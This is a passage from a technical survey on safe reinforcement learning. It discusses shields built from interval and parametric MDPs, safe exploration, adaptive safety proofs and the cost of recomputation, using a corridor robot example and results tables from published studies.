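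A designer could keep most of the benefit by choosing random actions only from those the optimistic shield allows. Under coverage, that shield blocks only actions that are truly too risky, so it would exclude the jump and keep the fast step. This approach still doesn't bound the risk of a whole run, and nobody seems to have tested it. Brorholt and colleagues suggest a different refinement, directing the random steps toward states and actions with little data.

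The optimistic shield collects data fastest because it lets the robot go fast in every cell from the start. This happens to be acceptable at the true slip chance of 0.004, but if the chance were at the expert's upper limit, nearly half of the first crossings would end in the pit. The researchers also propose starting with an optimistic shield and gradually raising the required safety level, which they have not yet tried. The early runs would then carry the most risk, so the method suits a training period in which failures do little harm.

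### Spending spare risk on tests

The randomised budget shield gives up the least safety, since every crossing stays within the limit. Research on constrained MDPs, in which the expected cost of a run must stay below a limit, has used the same idea for some years. If a fall costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost of a corridor crossing is the probability of a fall, so the 5% requirement is a limit of this kind.

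These methods typically begin with a policy that is already safe with some margin. *DOPE* (2021) assumes the most favourable rewards and transition probabilities that the data allow, but adds a margin for uncertainty to the costs when it checks them against the limit. Early in training this margin can be so large that no policy passes, so DOPE follows a safe baseline policy for a fixed number of runs, until the data are good enough for some policy to pass.

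*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) also needs a safe policy to start from, but its proof requires only an upper bound on that policy's constraint cost, which an expert can supply. In the corridor, given the range for slow steps, always going slow fails at most 1.98% of the time, which leaves 3.02 percentage points of allowed failure probability for tests. An expert may therefore help a shield learn more by tightly bounding the risk of the safest behaviour than by guessing the risk of the action under test.

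When no safe policy is available, finding one requires some risk. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a variant for this case. It tries out policies in a first block of runs, then combines them into a single policy that picks among them at random. It estimates the combined policy's safety margin, subtracting an allowance for statistical error, and relies on that policy for the rest of training. The first block has no safe policy to fall back on, so the designer must be able to tolerate failures there.

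A shield that permits a test does not make the agent carry it out. The corridor robot will go fast because speed earns reward, but an agent has no reason to take an action that promises little reward, even if the result would relax the shield elsewhere. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second constraint, which requires each run to collect a minimum amount of information. The agent therefore departs from its most rewarding policy only when that policy would collect too little.

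They also explain why optimism about rewards is not enough under a safety limit. An optimistic agent that must stay within a certified set of policies can choose well inside that set without ever enlarging it to include the best policy.

Their method handles continuous states, such as a car's position and speed. It draws many possible versions of the dynamics from a statistical model and requires the policy to meet the cost limit in all of them. With enough draws, one is probably close to the true dynamics, which gives a high-probability guarantee for every training run. However, the required number can be very large, and the researchers used far fewer in practice. The guarantee also needs a starting model with a known error bound, under which at least one policy is safe for every version of the dynamics the model allows. The researchers say the problem is ill-posed without such knowledge,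 because no policy can be certified as safe.

### Data from somewhere else

In a simulator, the designer can safely sample actions that the shield would block. Hamel-De le Court's group sampled every action in every state in simulation, and they note that simulating only the safety-relevant part of the environment is enough. But the resulting ranges describe the simulator, not the real environment. Suppose an expert believes that the simulator's slip chance for a fast step is within 0.01 of the real one. If the earlier data, four slips in 1,000 fast steps, came from this simulator, the upper limit rises from 0.0102 to 0.0202, and the budget shield allows one fast step instead of three. Even endless simulation at the same slip rate could not lower the limit below 0.014, which allows two. If the expert underestimates the gap, the guarantee fails as it does with a wrong range.

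Recorded data describe the real environment but cover only actions someone has already taken. If the people or programs that produced the log also went slow in every cell, the log does not change the range for fast steps, and if they went fast, they took the risk earlier. Brorholt and colleagues raise this objection to collecting all the data before building a shield, because that plan ignores safety during collection. The objection is weaker where logs already exist, for instance from human drivers.

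### Growing a set of states known to be safe

Another approach lets the agent learn about unvisited states from similar ones it has visited. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined exploration as safe if the agent can always return. They showed that finding the best exploration policy under this rule is NP-hard, so they searched a smaller set of policies that are still guaranteed to be safe.

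Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the requirement that the agent be able to return with a statistical model of danger. Their agent always ends up where it intends to go and knows which places connect. It doesn't know each place's safety value, which must stay above a threshold $h$ and could be based on, for example, how steep the ground is. It can take noisy measurements of that value wherever it goes.

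The method, SafeMDP, rests on smoothness, meaning that the safety value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $l(s')$ is a lower confidence limit for a place $s'$ that the agent has certified, then another place $s$ is also safe when

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \geq h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. With a threshold of 0, a lower limit of 0.5 and an $L$ of 0.2 per metre, one certified place vouches for everything within 2.5 metres. The agent may enter a newly certified place only if it can get there and back through safe places. It then heads for the place with the widest confidence range among those whose measurement could enlarge the safe set.

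Turchetta and colleagues prove that, given the smoothness assumption and a known safe starting set, two things hold with a chosen high probability. The agent never visits an unsafe place, and after a finite number of measurements it has found everything it could safely reach, to within a set accuracy.

In a test on elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill and a crater, a simulated rover using SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. Without the requirement that it be able to return, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety requirement, it eventually tried a slope that was too steep, as did a rover that moved at random. A version that simply measured the most uncertain safe place stayed safe but covered little ground. The tests used narrower confidence ranges than SafeMDP's theorem requires, because the full ones make the rover very cautious.

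A recent successor, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026), provides the same kind of guarantee with much less computation. It replaces the statistical model, whose updates slow down sharply as data accumulate, with local weighted averages whose computation time doesn't grow with the number of measurements. On synthetic maps and Martian terrain, its agent found nearly three times as many safe states as the older kind of method, in a fraction of the time and without entering an unsafe state. The method requires $L$ to be known and assumes that every move succeeds.

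*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows moves with random outcomes, such as a rover skidding on sand, but it assumes that the probabilities of those outcomes are known and that the robot starts in a set of states where some action is certain to keep it safe. The corridor has no such set because even a slow step can slip.

These three methods learn which states are unsafe, while a shield built on an interval model starts with a list of unsafe states and learns the probabilities of reaching them. Smoothness could still help if the designer assumed it across actions. Suppose the robot's speed had twelve settings above slow, with fast as the highest, and an expert said that each setting raises the slip chance by at most 0.005. The slip chance at the sixth setting would then be at most 0.032, which the threshold shield allows in every cell. If the robot took 300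 steps at that setting without a slip, the upper limit there would fall to about 0.012, and the limit at the tenth setting would be 0.032. Another 300 steps without a slip at the tenth setting would lower the limit for fast steps to 0.022, and the shield would allow them everywhere. The robot would never have taken a step that the shield forbade. This argument depends entirely on the expert's figure of 0.005, and if the slip chance jumps by more than that at some setting, the robot will find out by falling.

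## What is gained when transitions share unknown parameters?

If an expert can say how two actions are related, the robot can learn about one by taking the other. Suppose the expert knows that a fast step slips eight times as often as a slow one, which is true in the corridor (0.004 against 0.0005). The robot makes 1,000 crossings at slow speed and slips five times in 10,000 steps. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of slipping on a slow step is then 0.00016 to 0.00117. Multiplying by eight gives 0.0013 to 0.0093 for a fast step, although the robot has never taken one.

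With these upper limits, the budget shield allows four fast steps instead of one. The ratio also removes the exploration trap that arose when the expert put the slip chance of a fast step at 0.001 to 0.06. The slow steps now bring the upper limit well below 0.033, the level at which the threshold shield allows fast steps everywhere, because 10,000 slow steps with five slips give as much information as 1,250 fast steps with five slips.

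If the expert is less sure and puts the ratio between 6 and 10, the upper limit on a fast step's slip probability is 0.0117 and the shield allows three fast steps. If the expert fixes the ratio at 8 but the true ratio is 30, a fast step slips with probability 0.015. The shield still allows four fast steps at a calculated risk of 4.4%, but the true risk is 6.1%. This error cannot be detected from slow steps alone.

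### From counts to a region of parameters

Schnitzer and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general method for parametric MDPs. The method starts from recorded transitions and a model with known formulas but unknown parameters.

1. **Pool the counts.** Transitions with exactly the same formula are repeated trials of one event, so the method adds up their counts and computes one range for all of them. This step is older and goes by the name of parameter tying.
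2. **Turn each range into a constraint.** If the range for a formula $f$ is $[l_f, u_f]$, the parameter values $\theta$ must satisfy $l_f \leq f(\theta) \leq u_f$.
3. **Intersect the constraints.** The values that satisfy all of them form a region

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\theta : l_f \leq f(\theta) \leq u_f \ \text{ for every formula } f\}.$$

Pooling gives each range more samples. It also divides the allowed error $\delta$ among formulas instead of transitions, and there are usually far fewer formulas. One of the Mars rover models in the tests has almost three million transitions but only 943 formulas. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every range holds, and the true parameters then lie in $\mathcal{U}$.

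The rover has two channel reliabilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, so each constraint is a strip in the plane and $\mathcal{U}$ is the polygon where all the strips overlap. Data from one position therefore narrow the ranges at others, including positions where the rover has never sent a command.

Intersecting ranges doesn't use all the information in the data. Suppose the corridor robot also takes 1,000 fast steps and slips four times. There are now two formulas, $q$ for a slow step and $8q$ for a fast one, and the 5% error is split equally between them. The slow steps put $q$ between 0.00014 and 0.00128, and the fast steps put it between 0.00011 and 0.0014. The fast steps therefore don't narrow the range from the slow steps, and the upper limit for a fast step is 0.0102. A single calculation would combine the data into nine slips in the equivalent of 18,000 slow steps. That lowers the upper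 limit for a fast step to about 0.0076 and allows six fast steps instead of four.

Schnitzer's group tested a method that fits all the counts together by regression and draws an ellipsoid around the estimate. Its results were mostly looser than those from the intersected ranges, but they were tighter on the largest aircraft model.

### Why the region is hard to use

Suppose a drone passes a wall on its left and later a wall on its right. At each wall there is a 10% chance of a gust, which blows left with probability $\theta$ and right with probability $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0.3 and 0.6. A high $\theta$ makes the first wall more dangerous and the second one safer. For any fixed $\theta$ in this range, the drone hits a wall at most 9.8% of the time. If an adversary can choose $\theta$ separately at each wall, it picks 0.6 at the first and 0.3 at the second, which raises the risk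 to 12.6%.

When the adversary must use one $\theta$ throughout, the uncertainty set is not rectangular. The robust Bellman equation then no longer applies, because the worst value at one wall depends on what happens at the other. The best policy may also need memory, for example to use the direction of the early gusts. Finding the best policy against such an adversary is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, point out that the problem is NP-hard for policies without memory even if the adversary has only two fully known environments to choose from.

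The corridor avoids the problem because a higher slip chance is worse in every cell, so letting the adversary vary its choice does not make the worst case any worse. All of the corridor's gain from sharing parameters therefore comes from the data. The drone also gains from excluding impossible combinations, and this second gain is the one that takes a lot of computation.

### Parameter lifting

The usual remedy is to let the adversary choose parameter values independently at each state again, and to limit the resulting conservatism in other ways. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Quatmann, Dehnert et al., 2016) does this with parameter lifting, which requires no data, only a range for each parameter, the form in which an expert would supply it.

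Their example is a biased coin tossed twice, where the chance $x$ of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The probability of getting heads and then tails is $x(1-x)$, which ranges from 0.21 to 0.25. Lifting gives each toss its own copy of $x$. The probability is then linear in each copy, so its extremes occur when each copy is either 0.3 or 0.6. The program can therefore replace each toss with a choice between two coins, one with a 0.3 chance of heads and one with 0.6, which leaves an ordinary MDP without parameters that standard software can solve. The resulting range, 0.12 to 0.42, contains the true range but is much wider.

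If the computed bounds are too wide to settle the question, the program splits the range of $x$ and tries again. Suppose the probability must be at most 0.35. The upper limit over the whole range is 0.42, which is too high to prove this. Splitting the range at 0.45 gives upper limits of 0.315 and 0.33, so the requirement holds for every value of $x$ in the range.

When the original model already has actions, the lifted model is a game between the agent, who picks actions, and the adversary, who picks endpoints of the parameter ranges. Quatmann's group proves that the game's answers are sound if no formula raises a parameter to a power ($xy$ is allowed, but $x^2$ is not) and no transition's probability becomes zero anywhere in the region.

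Tests of parameter lifting measured how quickly it could classify 95% of the possible parameter values as meeting or violating a requirement, with a limit of one hour. A vehicle model with 1.3 million states and two parameters took 27 minutes and 37 regions. A version with only 379 states but four parameters took 16 minutes and more than 600,000 regions, and one with 1,850 states and four parameters ran out of time. Each additional parameter multiplies the number of regions, so lifting handles large models much better than models with many parameters. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) develops finer approximations for models without a choice of actions.

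Splitting the parameter range is more useful for checking a shield than for building one. A shield needs a single continuation that is safe for every parameter value. Finding a safe continuation for each half of the range isn't enough, because the two may differ and the robot doesn't know which half contains the true value. Once a designer has fixed the allowed actions, lifting with splitting can determine whether every policy that uses only those actions is safe for every parameter value.

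### Three ways to loosen the region

Lifting starts from a box, in which each parameter has its own range. The region $\mathcal{U}$ is usually not a box, because the data also constrain the parameters jointly. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore propose three approximations, which differ in how much freedom they give the adversary. All three contain $\mathcal{U}$, so the guarantee still holds. They use linear programs, optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard solvers handle quickly.

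| What the adversary chooses separately | Preparation | Work in each round of value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one point of $\mathcal{U}$ for the whole model | None | NP-hard problem |
| A point of $\mathcal{U}$ for each state and action | None, or a list of the region's corners | One linear program, or a scan of the corners, for each state and action |
| A value for each formula | Two linear programs per formula | The sorting procedure for intervals |
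| A value for each parameter | Two linear programs per parameter | The sorting procedure for intervals |

The version with a separate choice for each state and action is the tightest of the three. Its linear programs all share the same region, so the solver can start each one from the previous round's solution. Listing the region's corners once is faster with only two or three parameters, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

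The per-formula version computes the lowest and highest value that each formula takes anywhere in $\mathcal{U}$, which gives an ordinary interval MDP whose ranges are never wider than the pooled ones. It can be looser than the version per state and action only when an action has more than two outcomes with different formulas, since the adversary can then set their probabilities almost independently. For an action with two outcomes, such as a step in the corridor, the two versions are equally tight.

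The per-parameter version usually takes the least work to prepare but loses the relation between the parameters. Suppose the rover has sent commands only from a place where both channels count equally, and the data show that the chance of success, $(\theta_1+\theta_2)/2$, is exactly 0.5. Each reliability could still be anything from 0 to 1, as long as the two add up to 1. The box around this region also allows both to be 0 or both to be 1, so the chance of success could again be anything from 0 to 1, even though the data had determined it. Intersecting the new ranges with the pooled ones fixes this.

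Linear programs require linear formulas, but some models contain products of parameters. For example, the expert's uncertain ratio $r$ makes the slip chance of a fast step $p = rq$, with $r$ between 6 and 10 and $q$ between 0.00016 and 0.00117. Schnitzer's group replaces each product with a new variable and four linear inequalities, known as McCormick envelopes, which enclose the true product as tightly as linear constraints can. The envelope is exact at the ends of the ranges. At the midpoint, $r = 8$ and $q = 0.000665$, it allows any $p$ from 0.0043 to 0.0063, while the true product is 0.0053. The method builds longer products one factor at a time and repeatedly tightens the limits on each variable, which also tightens the envelopes. The enlarged region still contains the true parameters.

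### When no parameter values fit

Separate ranges always allow at least one model, but a region can be empty. If the formulas are correct, the true parameters lie in $\mathcal{U}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, so

$$\Pr[\,\mathcal{U} = \emptyset\,] \leq \delta.$$

An empty region is therefore evidence against the expert's formulas, like the rejection of a hypothesis in a statistical test at significance level $\delta$. Schnitzer and colleagues count this as an advantage, because separate ranges would hide the mistake.

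A non-empty region is much weaker evidence that the formulas are right. Suppose the expert says the ratio is 8 when it is really 30, and the robot slips five times in the same 10,000 slow steps and 15 times in 1,000 fast steps. The fast steps alone give a fast-step slip chance of at least 0.0077, and the slow steps combined with the ratio give one of at most 0.0102. These ranges overlap, so nothing looks wrong, and the budget shield allows four fast steps at a true risk of 6.1%. Without the ratio, the same data would give an upper limit of about 0.026, and the shield would allow only one fast step. The region becomes empty only after about 3,000 fast steps with 45 slips. As with a combined range, a region that suddenly becomes very small is a warning.

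When the region is empty, Schnitzer's group falls back on the ranges from the data. A careful designer would also stop pooling data across cells, because if the expert wrongly assumed that all ten cells are equally slippery, a pooled range relies on the same assumption. Only separate counts for each cell avoid it.

### How much tighter the results were

Schnitzer and colleagues added their method to PRISM and tested it on six kinds of model, each in three sizes. For every model they recorded 100,000 runs in which the agent chose actions at random, and built ranges that all hold at once with 99.9% confidence. They then took the policy that is best under the true probabilities and computed its worst-case and best-case value in each approximation. The relative gap is the difference between these two values divided by the true value, so a smaller gap is better. The time limit was two hours.

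| Model | States | Pooled ranges | Per parameter | Per formula | Per state and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, 75 by 75 | 550,447 | 1.42 (522 s) | 1.28 (577 s) | 0.04 (580 s) | Out of time |
| Aircraft, 100 by 20 | 39,028 | 0.19 (30 s) | 0.29 (35 s) | 0.07 (40 s) | 0.05 (353 s) |
| Betting, 150 rounds | 93,825 | 3.98 (25 s) | 0.15 (38 s) | 0.15 (53 s) | 0.15 (38 s) |
| Customer engagement, 100 levels | 1,994 | 0.26 (5 s) | 127.35 (4 s) | 0.12 (1 s) | 0.12 (2 s) |
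| Two betting games at once, 20 rounds | 151,556 | 3.39 (21 s) | 0.22 (666 s) | Out of time | Out of time |

The gain is clearest for the rover. With pooled ranges, the policy's chance of completing the mission could be anywhere from 0 to 0.895. Ranges per formula narrow this to between 0.619 and 0.647, from the same data and in about the same time.

The per-parameter version can give very loose bounds, as in the engagement model. The model's five parameters are shares that must add up to 1, but the box drops that condition. The box bounds the expected cost between 16.6 and 5,422, while the pooled ranges bound it between 38.4 and 49.3. The per-formula version is the best compromise overall, but it needs two linear programs for each formula, and the double betting game has 185,209 formulas.

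The figures for the middle-sized underwater glider can't all be right. The three tighter methods give an expected travel time of about 59, but the pooled ranges, which should contain those values, start at 62.3. An appendix gives about 68 for one of the three methods, which does fit the pooled ranges, so the discrepancy may be a copying error. It doesn't affect the models in the table.

All of these are robust policies, not shields. But the per-formula version produces an interval MDP, which a designer could use with the threshold or budget shield without changing either shield. This MDP's ranges lie inside the pooled ones, so the $\theta$ rule and the budget shield would allow at least as many actions. However, the shield's guarantee would hold with 99.9% confidence only if every formula is correct, and the random runs that produced the data had no protection.

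In a further test, the agent guided its own data collection. It recomputed the model whenever the visit count for some state and action had doubled, then followed the policy that looked best under the most favourable parameters. Using the formulas cut the number of runs needed to reach a given certified performance by up to a factor of ten. A shield would have to restrict that policy and divide the allowed error among the updates.

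### Parameters that change from one day to the next

A shared parameter may be constant within a run but change between runs. For example, the wind may stay the same for a drone's whole flight but be different the next day. Schnitzer and colleagues (2024) deal with this case. They assume that each day's parameters come from an unknown distribution and cannot be observed directly. The drone can only learn about them by flying on different days and recording what happens.

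The method splits these sample days into training and verification days. It learns a policy from the training days, for example by building an interval model for each day, merging these into one model whose ranges cover them all, and computing the policy with the best worst-case value. It then builds a separate interval model for each verification day and computes the policy's worst-case value in that model. The lowest of these values is the guaranteed performance. The remaining risk is that a new day turns out worse than all the verification days.

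If the values were exact, this risk would be easy to bound. If a new day had probability $\varepsilon$ of falling below the guarantee, all 300 verification days would stay above it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{300}$, which is below 1% once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.5%. But the values are only lower bounds, and each has a small chance of being wrong. The proof allows for a few wrong ones, which makes the resulting $\varepsilon$ somewhat larger.

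In a simulated flight task with obstacles and 15 unknown parameters, the researchers used 300 verification days and up to a million flights on each. The policy's guaranteed chance of reaching the target without a crash was 0.710, and its true lowest value on those days was 0.711. With 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new days would fall below the guarantee, and 0.3% of 1,000 fresh days did. A designer who can accept more bad days can raise the guarantee by ignoring the worst verification days. Ignoring the worst ten raised the bound on the share of new days below the guarantee to 7.5%, and 5.7% of the fresh days fell below the new guarantee.

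Unlike a shield's guarantee, this one puts no limit on what happens during the bad 2.7% of days, and all the sample flights take place without protection. Three hundred verification days, plus as many for training, are easy to simulate but take well over a year with a real drone. On the other hand, nobody has to specify how much the wind can vary or supply formulas, though the method pools counts where an expert can say that two transitions depend on the parameters in the same way.

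### Proving the shield safe before the parameters are known

The methods described so far recompute the worst case when the ranges change. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove safety once, before the agent starts. An expert writes a model of the physics with unknown quantities, limits on those quantities, and a rule for which actions to allow given the limits. A person then uses proof software to prove that the rule is safe for every value of the limits, as long as the true quantities lie within them. During operation, the shield only has to put the current limits into the rule.

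One of their examples is a train at position $x$ with speed $v$ that has to stop before a point $e$. When the controller commands an acceleration $u$, the train's actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If $B$ is the strongest braking command, $\underline{\theta}$ a lower limit on $\theta$ and $\overline{\varphi}$ an upper limit on $\varphi$, then the train is sure to slow down at a rate of at least $\underline{\theta}B - \overline{\varphi}$. The shield keeps it in states where

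$$x + \frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta}B - \overline{\varphi})} \leq e,$$

so that it can always stop in time. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and $B$ is 1 metre per second squared. With limits of 0.8 and 0.2, the shield must reserve 333 metres for braking. If measurements tighten the limits to 0.95 and 0.05, it reserves 222 metres. The framework requires the safety condition to become easier to meet as the limits tighten, so that better knowledge can never make a safe state count as unsafe.

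The limits tighten through noisy measurements. The designer sets a total probability of error, called the safety budget, and every statistical update uses part of it to account for the added risk of error from looking at the data repeatedly. Once the budget is used up, the limits and the shield stop changing. A separate learned policy decides when to use the budget and how many measurements to average. It must decide without seeing the measured values, since it could otherwise pick the favourable ones, and no measurement may be used in more than one update.

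Feng's group proves that the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget if the initial limits and the physics model are correct. These shields are the closest published example of an expert-specified starting point, because an engineer supplies the initial limits. However, those limits apply to physical quantities such as the slope of a track, not to transition probabilities.

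The framework was tested on simulated trains, a robot and an aircraft. The table gives the average return after training for an agent with no shield, one with the adaptive shield, and one whose shield kept its starting limits.

| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed limits | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train that goes up and down one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
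| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and little noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, even slopes and more noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot that looks for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft that avoids another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

No shielded agent crashed during or after training. The fixed shield lost performance because it never tightened its starting limits, and in four of the five settings the adaptive shield recovered most or all of that loss. Shielding added at most 15% to the running time.

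The robot in the fourth row has to cross a river on a bridge whose position it doesn't know, and it can see the bridge only when it is nearby with its lamp on. Under the fixed limits it could never cross. With the adaptive shield, the agent learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. It looked for information because the reward was on the other side, so the result doesn't show that an agent would do this without such a reward.

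In the varied-track task, the unknown is the slope at every point of the track, which is a function rather than a few numbers. The expert supplies a smoothness limit like SafeMDP's $L$, so a measurement at one place also bounds the slope's effect nearby. Averaging more measurements reduces the noise but includes places further away. The learned policy used large batches of measurements where the sensors were noisy and the slopes even, and smaller batches where the slopes were irregular. It did at least about as well as the best fixed rule in both settings.

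The method requires that at least one safe action always exists, and the expert has to prove it. A train meets this requirement because it can always brake, but the corridor robot has no such action, so the expert could not complete the proof. Feng's shields bound the probability that their limits are wrong, but they cannot allow a robot a 5% risk of failing by chance.

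## How can the shield be recomputed cheaply as the bounds shrink?

Feng's shields need no recomputation because a person proves one rule safe for every setting of the limits. A shield built from an interval model has no such rule, so its designer has to recompute the worst case when the ranges change, possibly hundreds of times during training. But a shield computed for wide ranges stays sound for narrower ranges inside them, so the designer can often postpone the recomputation or stop it halfway.

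### The cost of one recomputation

Robust value iteration updates every state once per sweep. In an ordinary MDP, a sweep needs one multiplication and one addition for each transition. In an interval model, it must also run the adversary's sorting procedure for every state and action. Sorting $b$ next states takes about $b \log_2 b$ comparisons, so with ten next states a robust sweep takes perhaps two or three times as long as an ordinary one. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts sorting with a general linear-programming solver, whose running time on the same problem grows roughly as $b^{3.5}$.

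With a time limit of $h$ steps, the calculation takes $h$ sweeps. The corridor needs ten sweeps, each over twenty cell-speed pairs. Brorholt's default look-ahead needs 100 sweeps over at most 2,000 states, which a laptop does quickly. Without a time limit, the program repeats the sweeps until the values settle, and the number of sweeps depends on how long runs last under the worst probabilities.

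### Do narrower ranges save time?

A sweep still goes through every transition in the graph, so narrower ranges don't make it faster. It gets shorter only if the data rule out a transition, or if a range shrinks to a single value and leaves the adversary no choice.

The number of sweeps doesn't change either if there is a time limit, but without one it can fall a lot as the bounds shrink. Suppose a robot keeps trying a gate until it opens, and each try carries a small risk of slipping. The adversary gives the gate its lowest chance of opening, $\ell$, so each sweep multiplies the remaining error in the computed risk by about $1-\ell$. If the chance of opening lies between 0.01 and 0.99, cutting the error to a millionth of its starting value takes about 1,375 sweeps. If it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, that takes 28.

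The experiments of Schnitzer and colleagues allow a rough test, because they solved the same models with wider and narrower ranges built from the same data. They reported solving times, not sweeps:

| Model | States | Solving time, pooled ranges | Solving time, ranges per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater glider | 4,757 | 52.4 s | 1.9 s |
| Customer engagement | 1,994 | 5.3 s | 0.8 s |
| Betting, 150 rounds | 93,825 | 19.5 s | 17.9 s |
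| Aircraft | 39,028 | 26.3 s | 30.3 s |
| Mars rover | 550,447 | 505.7 s | 518.8 s |

The glider behaves like the robot at the gate, with a worst-case journey of about 35,000 steps under the pooled ranges and 76 under the narrower ones. The betting game always ends after 150 rounds, so its computation time hardly changes. The smaller differences in time mean little, since the same paper gives 3.3 seconds for an aircraft model in one table and 0.4 seconds in another. Even for the glider, the 47 seconds spent computing the narrower ranges cancel most of the time saved.

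### How hard the exact calculation is

With a time limit, the computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, and no open question remains. Exact answers are harder to get without a time limit, and the known results don't fully apply to shields.

In 2013, Puggelli and colleagues showed that a program can verify interval models in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál (2014), in *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs*, took up the same problem and looked for ways to shrink the models first. PCTL is a temporal logic with probability thresholds. To verify a PCTL requirement is to show that it holds whatever the agent does, so the agent and the adversary are effectively on the same side. This fits the question of whether a fixed list of allowed actions is safe, as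 in Reed and Lahijanian's method. The program needs a number $\beta(s)$ for each state that satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\beta(s') \leq \beta(s) \quad \text{for every allowed } a \text{ and every admissible } T,$$

and standard techniques turn this into a linear program.

The unavoidable risk $\beta$ in the budget shield assumes that the agent picks its safest action, so the condition has to hold for only one action in each state. A linear program cannot express this requirement because all of its constraints must hold at once. Suilen and colleagues note in their survey that the natural analogue of the ordinary linear program is therefore nonconvex, while the version in which the agent and the adversary cooperate is easy to solve.

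*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies an agent playing against the adversary for rewards that count less the later they come. A program can compute the worst case of a fixed policy in polynomial time, so deciding whether some policy reaches a given threshold is in NP. A polynomial-time method for that decision problem would also solve parity games in polynomial time. Researchers have long sought such a method for these two-player games on graphs.

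Better running-time guarantees are known if the discount factor $\gamma$, which makes a reward $k$ steps away count $\gamma^k$ times as much, is fixed in advance. Robust policy iteration starts from any policy, computes its worst case, switches each state to the action with the best worst case, and repeats until nothing changes. Pérez proves that this takes polynomial time for all interval models. Asadi's group had proved a stronger result in January 2026 for models in which every next state of an action has the same margin around its estimate. For these models the method is strongly polynomial, so the number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have. The corridor meets this condition because any action with two outcomes does. A fast step has a slip chance of 0.0105 plus or minus 0.0095, and its chance of advancing has the same margin. The three-outcome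 example doesn't meet the condition because its ranges have different widths, 0.04 and 0.30.

Neither proof covers the probability of staying safe, which has no discount. For $n$ states and $m$ actions, Asadi's group bounds the number of policy changes by a multiple of

$$n\,m\,\frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log \gamma}.$$

The fraction is about 22 for a $\gamma$ of 0.9, 458 for 0.99 and 6,900 for 0.999, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The proof fails at a $\gamma$ of 1 because it relies on every round shrinking the error by at least the factor $\gamma$. Adding a discount to the safety calculation would make the shield too lenient, because with a $\gamma$ of 0.99, a fall at the end of a 100-step mission would count about a third as much as an immediate one.

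### Why the old shield stays sound

Suppose $\beta$ satisfies the robust Bellman inequality for the old ranges $\mathcal{T}$, and data narrow them to $\mathcal{T}'$, which lies inside $\mathcal{T}$. The adversary now has fewer options, so for every state and action

$$\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}'(s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\beta(s')\ \leq\ \max_{T\in\mathcal{T}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\beta(s').$$

The smallest left side over all actions is then at most the smallest right side, which is at most $\beta(s)$, so the old $\beta$ also satisfies the inequality for the new ranges. The soundness theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues holds for any $\beta$ that satisfies the inequality, even if it is not exact, so the designer can keep the old shield without computing anything.

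To get a less strict shield, the designer restarts value iteration from the old values. Let $\beta_0$ be the old $\beta$, and for every safe state let

$$\beta_{k+1}(s) = \min_a\ \max_{T\in\mathcal{T}'(s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\beta_k(s').$$

As just shown, the first sweep raises no value. Lowering a sweep's inputs never raises its outputs, so no later sweep raises a value either. Every $\beta_k$ therefore satisfies the inequality, and the designer can stop after any sweep with a sound shield at least as permissive as the old one.

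Suppose new data lower the upper limit on the risk of a slow step in the corridor from 0.002 to 0.001, while the limit for a fast step stays at 0.02. The exact unavoidable risk from the first cell falls from 1.98% to 1.00%, and the budget shield now allows two fast steps. The table shows the results of a restart in which each sweep updates all the cells at once. The last column is $\epsilon$ from the theorem on lost reward, which bounds the loss by $2B\epsilon$.

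| Sweeps after the restart | $\beta$ in the first cell | $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.49% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0 |

Even with no sweeps, the designer can use the new ranges in the spending rule, because the rule needs only the current state's ranges and $\beta$ for the next states. A robot that has gone fast in the first cell may then go fast again from the eighth cell onward, whereas the exact $\beta$ would let it do so in any cell. A single sweep gives the exact $\beta$ if the program works backwards from the tenth cell and uses each new value immediately.

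New data on fast steps in the corridor require no sweeps, because $\beta$ assumes slow steps. Lowering the fast limit from 0.02 to 0.0102 leaves $\beta$ unchanged, but the spending rule then allows three fast steps instead of one. In general, the designer needs to recompute $\beta$ only when data narrow the range of an action that is, or could become, the safest in its state.

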